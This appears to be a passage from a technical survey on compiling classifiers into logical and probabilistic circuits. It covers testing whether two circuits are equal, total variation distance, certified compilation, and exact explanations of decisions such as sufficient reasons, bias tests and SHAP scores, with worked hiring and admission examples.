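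Two recent forms avoid the growth from compression. The tree decision diagrams of Capelli and colleagues are canonical for a given vtree, as small as possible for their kind, and easy to combine, but SDDs can be exponentially smaller, as *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (2026) notes. *Factor Rank* (De Colnet and Szeider, 2026) uses linear algebra to reduce the size. A tree decision diagram needs a node for each distinct function that can remain when some variables are fixed, while the *Factor Rank* form needs only as many nodes as there are linearly independent functions among them. For Bova's counting function, that number is at most $n+2$ with any vtree, while tree decision diagrams need exponential size. The form is still unique, and a program can convert it to another vtree in time polynomial in the sizes of the input and the result. However, its entries can be negative, so its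 parts may be hard to interpret despite its small size.

### The probabilistic version

A probabilistic SDD, which Kisa and colleagues introduced in 2014, adds a probability to each case. The deterministic hiring circuit is a probabilistic SDD for the vtree with G on the left, and the version whose latent variable is the employer's decision is one for the vtree with H on the left. Both circuits represent the same distribution, and each is canonical for its own vtree.

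Compression now merges cases that lead to the same distribution. If both groups had a hiring rate of 0.56, compression would merge their cases. Learned numbers are almost never exactly equal, so cases with rates of 0.5600 and 0.5601 would stay separate and give a different graph. Most large learned circuits also aren't deterministic, and making them deterministic can take an exponential amount of computation.

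### Comparing circuits at random numbers

A randomized test can check two circuits for equality without a canonical form. Each distribution over yes-or-no variables corresponds to exactly one polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1, so two circuits are equal exactly when their polynomials are equal. The test compares the polynomials at random numbers, where different polynomials rarely agree. Broadrick and colleagues also use this correspondence for marginals.

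To evaluate the polynomial, a program replaces each input node over G by $P(G{=}1)\,g+P(G{=}0)\,(1-g)$, does the same for H, and runs the circuit as usual. With $g=2$ and $h=3$, the original hiring circuit gives

$$0.6\times1.1\times2.0+0.4\times(-0.4)\times(-1.0)=1.48,$$

and the deterministic one gives

$$0.5\times2\times1.52+0.5\times(-1)\times0.08=1.48.$$

These values aren't probabilities, but equal circuits must agree on them.

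Unequal circuits can give the same value at a test point by chance. Suppose someone edits the model to raise the probability of "G=1, hired" by 0.01 and of "G=0, hired" by 0.02, and lowers the corresponding "not hired" probabilities by the same amounts. Both circuits give 1.48 at $g=2$, $h=3$, but at $g=3$, $h=3$ the edited circuit gives 2.15 and the original gives 2.20.

Pote and Meel (2021) set out the error bound in *Testing Probabilistic Circuits*, where they adapt a test that Darwiche and Huang published in 2002. The auditor chooses an acceptable error $\delta$ and draws a random whole number from 1 to $n/\delta$ (rounded up) for each of the $n$ variables. Equal circuits always pass, and unequal ones pass with probability at most $\delta$. The bound holds because the difference between the polynomials is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, and a linear function that isn't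 zero everywhere is zero at no more than one point. Each variable therefore adds at most $\delta/n$ to the chance of missing the difference. For 1,000 variables and an error of one in a million, the random numbers range from 1 to a billion.

The only randomness is in the auditor's choice of numbers, so the bound holds even if someone designed the second circuit to deceive the auditor, as long as they couldn't predict the numbers.

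### Rounded weights

The bound assumes exact arithmetic and exact weights. In the hiring circuit with H on the left, P(G=1) is 0.62857… for those hired and 0.33636… for those not hired. If the file stores these weights as 0.629 and 0.336, the circuit gives 1.483 instead of 1.48 and fails the equality check. This result is correct, because rounding has changed the distribution slightly, but it probably doesn't tell the auditor what they wanted to know.

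Allowing a small tolerance doesn't solve this. At $g=200$, $h=150$, the same rounding makes the two results differ by about 24, so the size of a mismatch is a poor guide to the size of the change. A program can use exact fractions to avoid more rounding during the test, but this doesn't restore digits that the file has lost. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic adds its own errors. According to *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025), the precision of this arithmetic can be guaranteed when all weights are non-negative, but negative weights are harder. The term $1-g$ is negative whenever $g$ is above 1. Choosing random numbers between 0 and 1 avoids negative terms, but then a real difference between the circuits may be smaller than the rounding error.

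Deterministic tests exist for some circuits. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) gives one for mixtures of products, the form of the original hiring circuit. The test adds one variable at a time. Each partial record gives a list of $2k$ numbers, one for each component of the two mixtures. At most $2k$ of these lists can be linearly independent, and if the mixtures agree on the records that gave those lists, they agree on all the others. When the mixtures differ, the test returns a partial record that has a different probability under each, which shows an auditor where to look.

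De Colnet and Szeider give a polynomial-time test for whether a network that follows a vtree computes zero everywhere. Two circuits are equal if their difference is zero everywhere, so the test also decides, without randomness, whether two circuits with a shared vtree are equal. Randomized tests may still be faster, as they were in the experiments on probabilistic automata in *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011).

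### When nearly equal is enough

Two circuits trained from different random starts will almost never be exactly equal, so it makes more sense to ask how far apart they are. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest gap in any event's probability:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

For the rounded hiring circuit and the original, it is 0.0004. The auditor could reuse every event probability from the first audit with an error of at most 0.0004, though conditional probabilities could have larger errors.

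*Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing this distance exactly is #P-complete even when each circuit is a single product node. The proof uses the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers $a_i$ multiply to a given target. If variable $i$ is 1 with probability $a_i/(1+a_i)$, the probability of a record is proportional to the product of the $a_i$ whose variables are 1. The number of matching subsets therefore equals the number of records with one particular probability. Two carefully chosen total variation distances are enough to compute that number, so a fast way to compute the distances would solve the counting problem. But KL divergence is easy to compute for such circuits because it splits into one term per variable.

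Total variation distance is easier to approximate for some circuits. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) gives a deterministic method for mixtures of products, with a running time exponential in the number of components. Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues used randomness to remove that exponential dependence in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (September 2026). Their method also covers all smooth circuits that share a vtree, and they checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. At each branching point, the method keeps a weighted selection of partial records that approximately preserves the sum of absolute values for every linear combination of the nodes there. The estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true distance, even when that distance is tiny.

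The running time is polynomial but can still be very long. For 200 variables, 40 nodes at each branching point, an error of 10 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the formula allows about 7 billion partial records at each point, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

Pote and Meel's tester, Teq, solves an easier problem. It accepts two circuits if their total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$, rejects them if it is at least $\eta$, and may do either in between. Teq draws records from the first circuit and computes the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ for each record $x$. It then takes one minus the ratio if the ratio is below 1, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values approaches the total variation distance.

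For example, we can compare the original hiring circuit with one that has the same overall rates for G and H but treats them as independent. A hired applicant with G=1 contributes 1 − 0.28/0.352 = 0.205, and a rejected applicant with G=0 contributes 0.247. The other two kinds of applicant contribute 0, so the average approaches 0.144.

Pote and Meel tested Teq on 375 pairs of small random circuits and on 100 larger benchmarks, each paired with a nearby and a distant version. Teq was right every time and took less than an hour per test. On the larger benchmarks, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.2$, it needed 294 samples. The tests used weighted logical circuits rather than circuits learned from data, and the two circuits in each larger pair differed only in their weights.

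With the same settings, Teq could accept the circuit that treats G and H as independent, although that circuit has no hiring gap. Errors in the probabilities of rare events are even easier to miss. The model that underestimates the one-in-a-thousand hazard is only 0.001 away from the truth, so an auditor who cares about the hazard should query its probability in both circuits.

### A compiler that shows its work

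When a program compiles a formula into a circuit, an auditor may want proof that the two are equal. Ordinary compilers output only the circuit, so a bug can make every later answer wrong. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) describes one remedy, in which the compiler labels every "no" in a decision graph with the part of the formula that causes it. A checker can verify these labels in polynomial time.

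Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, cover a wider range of circuits. Their system produces a certificate alongside the circuit. For the interview policy, the formula could be "D or T, and E or T", and the circuit could have two cases: T is true, or T is false while D and E are both true. The checker verifies three things:

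- Every applicant who satisfies the formula satisfies the circuit.
- Every applicant who satisfies the circuit satisfies the formula.
- The products have disjoint scopes and the cases don't overlap.

With the third condition, the checker can count bottom-up. The first case covers four of the eight kinds of applicant and the second covers one, so the policy admits five. Bryant and colleagues wrote a checker in Lean and proved it correct there, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

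In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) turn such certificates into Lean theorems about the original formula. They succeeded on 96 of 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, with certificates of up to 33.9 GB. A faster, unverified checker for the same certificates gave wrong counts in 7 of their 91 tests. The verified checker also depended on two unproved lemmas, but Fichte and Szeider have since removed this dependence.

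A circuit can only be certified against a formal source, such as a formula. A circuit learned from hiring records has no such source, so a certificate could at most show that two versions of the circuit are equal. Even when there is a formula, the certificate doesn't show that the formula describes the policy the employer intended.

### What carries over between equal circuits

If two circuits are equal, every answer from an audit of one also holds for the other, but so does every flaw the audit missed. For example, if the approved circuit discriminates in a way that no auditor checked for, a proof of equality guarantees that the deployed circuit does too.

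An interpretation of one circuit's components may not apply to an equal circuit. The equal hiring circuits have different latent variables, and the tests compare only the distribution over G and H, so an auditor's notes on one circuit's components could be wrong for the other. A program could prove that two circuits with hundreds of millions of weights are equal even though nobody can read either of them.

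## Can a compiled circuit explain a classifier's decisions?

If a model rejects an applicant, they may want to know which facts about them led to the decision, and whether it depended on something like their sex or ethnicity. For some classifiers, a program can answer both questions exactly by first compiling the classifier into a logical circuit, so the applicant doesn't need to read the whole model.

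The original hiring circuit becomes a classifier if it predicts a hire whenever P(H=1 | G) is at least 0.5. That probability is 0.704 for G=1 and 0.416 for G=0, so the classifier predicts a hire exactly when the formula "G=1" is true. Compiling a classifier means finding such a formula, written as a circuit of ANDs and ORs that makes the same decision as the classifier on every input. The formula doesn't keep the probabilities, so it would be the same if the probability for G=1 were 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would change the formula, because the classifier would then predict a hire for everyone.

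### From probabilities to a decision diagram

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile classifiers into decision diagrams. One of their examples is a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. It decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has work experience, has good grades, passed the entrance exam, and is applying for the first time. Every applicant starts with a 30 per cent probability of admission, and the classifier admits those whose probability given all four features is at least 50 per cent.

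The program adds one feature at a time to the diagram and merges branches that lead to the same decisions from then on. Suppose it reads experience and grades first. An applicant with experience but poor grades has a probability of 12 per cent, and one with good grades but no experience has 14 per cent. In both cases the probability can reach 50 per cent only if the applicant passed the exam and hasn't applied before. The program therefore merges the two branches, although their probabilities differ. The finished diagram has five nodes, compared with 15 in the full tree.

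A naive Bayes classifier with $n$ yes-or-no features can be compiled into a diagram whose size is at most proportional to $2^{n/2}$. For the broader class of tree-shaped networks with hidden variables, the bound is $2^{3n/4}$. Compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so a much better general bound on the running time is unlikely. The main case study is a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. It is 91 per cent accurate, and its diagram has 630 nodes.

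### Sufficient and complete reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an input's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a panel of three, A, B and C, admits an applicant if at least two vote yes. If all three vote yes, any two of those votes are enough to guarantee admission, so there are three sufficient reasons: A and B, A and C, and B and C.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, combine all the sufficient reasons for a decision into one formula, the complete reason. They show how to get it from a decision diagram without listing the reasons one by one. If the panel's diagram reads A's vote first, it represents the formula

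$$\left[A\wedge(B\vee C)\right]\;\vee\;\left[\neg A\wedge(B\wedge C)\right].$$

A program could try deleting every case whose conditions the input fails. Since A voted yes, this would delete the second case and leave $A\wedge(B\vee C)$, which misses the reason "B and C". The algorithm therefore begins by adding a third case to every choice, in which both branches hold and the tested feature doesn't matter. At the root, the added case simplifies to $B\wedge C$. Deleting the failed conditions now gives

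$$\left[A\wedge(B\vee C)\right]\;\vee\;\left[B\wedge C\right],$$

which contains all three reasons. Both steps take time proportional to the size of the diagram, even when the number of sufficient reasons is exponential.

### Testing for a protected feature

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature.

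In one example, a classifier admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob is a man from a rich town who has good grades but failed the exam, so he is admitted. The decision has two sufficient reasons, "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town". Both include a protected feature (sex or town), so the decision is biased. Changing only his sex or only his town wouldn't reverse it, but changing both would.

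Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. The minimal reasons for admitting her are "good grades and passed the exam" and "good grades and rich town". The first contains no protected feature, so the decision about her is unbiased. The second contains one, the rich town, and this proves that the classifier is biased, because a feature appears in a minimal reason only if it can change the decision for somebody. For example, a woman with good grades who failed the exam gets in only if she comes from a rich town. An auditor can therefore find evidence of a biased classifier in an unbiased decision, but finding no such evidence in one decision doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased.

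Given the complete reason, the program can test a single decision in one pass. It replaces every condition on an unprotected feature with "true" and checks whether the remaining formula is always true. For Bob, the remaining formula is "male or rich town", which can be false.

This test detects only direct use of a feature. A classifier that doesn't take an applicant's sex as an input always passes, no matter how much its acceptance rates differ between men and women. Comparing those rates requires a distribution over applicants, which a logical circuit doesn't have.

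### Correct explanations that nobody could read

If the panel had 21 members and all of them voted yes, every set of 11 votes would be a sufficient reason. There are 352,716 such sets, and reading one every ten seconds would take about 41 days without a break. The decision diagram has only 121 nodes, one for each combination of yes and no counts that leaves the outcome undecided. A person would say "at least 11 of the 21 voted yes", but a sufficient reason lists particular members' votes, so it cannot express that general rule.

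*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) acknowledges that listing the reasons can be impractical and recommends working with the complete reason instead. A program can use the complete reason to run tests such as the one for bias, but a person who wants to understand it has another circuit to read.

The Congress classifier has a milder form of the same problem. For one correctly classified Republican, Shih and colleagues found 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest each list nine of his 16 votes. None of the classifier's decisions has a sufficient reason with fewer than nine votes.

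They also define a shorter kind of explanation, the smallest set of his yes votes that would have been enough. Three of his seven would do, for example those on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. Three votes are easier to take in than nine, but they guarantee much less, only that he would still count as a Republican if he reversed his other four yes votes and kept all nine no votes.

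### Small neural networks

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, extended compilation to neural networks whose inputs and neurons take only the values 0 and 1. Each neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold. In one example, the neuron outputs 1 when

$$1.15A+0.95B-1.05C\ge0.52.$$

Checking the eight possible inputs shows that this function is true exactly when at least two of A, B and "not C" are true. Many other sets of weights give the same function. The program compiles each neuron separately, connects the results, and turns the whole network into an SDD.

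The case study used black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 16 pixels by 16. Shi and colleagues compiled a network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74 per cent accuracy into an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. If those three are fixed, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. The researchers then filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. The explanation was easy to read and completely correct, and it exposed a serious fault in the network. They also found a block of pixels near the middle that could never affect the output.

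Two other networks, trained to tell 1 from 2, had similar accuracies of 98.18 and 96.93 per cent. Averaged over all possible images, reversing a decision took at least 11.77 pixel changes for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Most possible images look like random noise, however, and on the test images the averages were much closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

Precise weights make compilation harder. For a single neuron with 256 inputs, weights rounded to two digits gave 98.6 per cent accuracy, but with five digits all ten attempts to compile it ran out of memory.

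### What has been compiled since

The best recent results for Bayesian network classifiers involve a few dozen features at most. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) speed up compilation by checking whether the features read so far settle the class. Their program finished 492 of 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, with a limit of four hours each, while the previous best method finished 166. One classifier with 22 features accepts about 1.7 million of its 4.2 million possible inputs, and its circuit has 2,453 nodes. Compiling it took 30 seconds, down from nearly seven hours.

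Zhang and Darwiche also allow more than two classes and use a more informative kind of reason for features with several values. In a toy example, a patient with high blood pressure and a normal heart rate has disease type 2. An ordinary sufficient reason consists of those two facts. In the more general version, blood pressure is high or low and heart rate is normal or high, so a reader learns that low blood pressure would have led to the same diagnosis.

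Work on deeper networks mostly avoids compilation. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use solvers that search for inputs satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. They guide the search with the activations of internal neurons and report explaining deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle. Solvers generally scale better than compilation, as Shi and colleagues point out, but a compiled circuit can also be used to compute quantities that require counting, such as the average robustness of a network. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) instead restricts networks for yes-or-no tasks, during training, to parts that people can read as logical formulas.

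### Which explanations can a computer find quickly?

Finding one sufficient reason is easy on many circuits. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, start with all of an input's features and go through them one at a time, removing each feature if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. Each check takes polynomial time on a deterministic and decomposable logical circuit, a class that includes SDDs and ordered decision diagrams. Each further reason takes one call to a solver. In tests on 11 data sets, no input had more than 36 sufficient reasons, and listing all the explanations for an input took under 0.2 seconds.

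The order of release determines which reason the reader sees. On the three-person panel, releasing A first gives "B and C", and releasing C first gives "A and B". A company that always released the protected features first would report a reason without them whenever one exists, so it would never show Lisa the reason that mentions her town. It couldn't hide the bias in Bob's case, because all his reasons include a protected feature.

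The table draws on Huang and colleagues, the SHAP results below, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020). The decision graphs in the table test each feature at most once on any path. A perceptron is a single neuron with a threshold.

| Question | Decision graph | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features fix the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
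| Find one sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete (believed harder than NP) |
| Can at most $k$ changes reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features are accepted? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| SHAP scores, with independent features | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |

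The shortest sufficient reason is hard to find even on a decision tree, and Darwiche and Ji (2022) report the same difficulty for SDDs in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*. For a perceptron, a program can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and keep the strongest until the remaining features can't reverse it. Naive Bayes classifiers are similarly easy, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). Someone who only wants a short reason from either kind of classifier can therefore skip the NP-hard compilation.

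### SHAP scores

SHAP, a widely used method, gives each feature of an input a score instead of listing reasons. A feature's score is how much the model's expected output changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. The scores add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output.

Computing a classifier's SHAP scores also gives its average output, which for a yes-or-no classifier amounts to counting the inputs it accepts. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing the scores and computing the average are equally hard for any model if the features are independent. This makes SHAP intractable for logistic regression, which many people consider transparent. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) show in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and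 Decomposable Boolean Circuits* that computing the scores takes polynomial time on circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable, but is #P-hard if either property is removed.

Real features are rarely independent. With a naive Bayes distribution over the features, the scores are hard to compute even for simple functions, so a compiled circuit doesn't help in general.

SHAP shortens the explanation for the 21-person panel from 352,716 reasons to 21 scores, one per member. But very different rules can produce the same scores. Suppose a second panel of three admits an applicant if the number of yes votes is odd. When everyone votes yes, both panels admit the applicant. Both also admit on half of all possible combinations of votes, so by symmetry each vote scores 1/6 on either panel. Yet changing any one vote would reverse the second panel's decision but not the first's. The sufficient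 reasons show this difference. The first panel has three, each a pair of votes, while the second has only one, which contains all three votes.

### Does easy to compute mean easy to understand?

Barceló and colleagues use results like those in the table to compare how interpretable models are. For a given question, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first. By this definition, decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, as most people would expect. For the question about reversing a decision, networks with 6 layers are also more interpretable than networks with 36, under a standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) applies the same definition to statements such as "you would have been rejected even with a higher income",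 and also calls perceptrons and decision graphs "strictly more interpretable" than networks with several layers.

Compiling a network into a circuit doesn't make the reasons for its decisions easier for people to understand. A sufficient reason depends only on which decisions the classifier makes, and compiling doesn't change those. The three-pixel reason for the digit 0 is the same whether a program finds it in the network or in the SDD, though the time needed to find it differs.

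Polynomial time is also measured relative to the model's size, so a larger model can rank as more tractable. Every question above takes polynomial time on a complete table of decisions, but for 30 yes-or-no features that table has about a billion rows, too many for a person to read. The ranking also changes with the question, since perceptrons rank above decision graphs for finding the shortest reason but below them for counting.

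Barceló and colleagues say that their notion of interpretability isn't definitive and that most definitions refer to people. Low complexity is still valuable, because without it an auditor may never get a guaranteed explanation of a large model's decision. Whether the explanation helps a reader has to be tested with readers, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and Darwiche measure only running times, circuit sizes and numbers of explanations. A test could show people a sufficient reason and ask them to predict the classifier's decision on a new case.

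### Shorter explanations that are probably right

A sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Explanations can be shorter if they only have to hold with high probability. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) uses a probabilistic circuit to represent how the features occur together. One of its measures is the probability that the decision stays the same once the other features are known. Another is the classifier's average output over those features.

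If seven members of the 21-person panel vote yes and the rest vote at random, admission is 97 per cent likely. Certainty takes 11 yes votes, so accepting 97 per cent shortens the explanation by four votes, but there are still 116,280 sets of seven to choose from. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows when a program can efficiently find a set of features that meets the required probability but would fall below it if any single feature were dropped. If features can be fixed in the representation in polynomial time, finding such a set takes polynomial time exactly when counting does. Circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable meet both conditions.

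The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If each member independently votes yes 70 per cent of the time, the panel admits 97 per cent of all applicants. The shortest explanation that is at least 95 per cent reliable is then an empty list. It meets the threshold because nearly everyone gets in, but it gives the applicant no information about their own case.

A tolerance of 5 per cent can also hide discrimination. Suppose a classifier rejects all members of a group, whatever their other features, and the group makes up 3 per cent of applicants. An explanation for an accepted applicant can then leave out group membership and still be 97 per cent reliable. The exact reasons would all include group membership, and Darwiche and Hirth's test relies on this.
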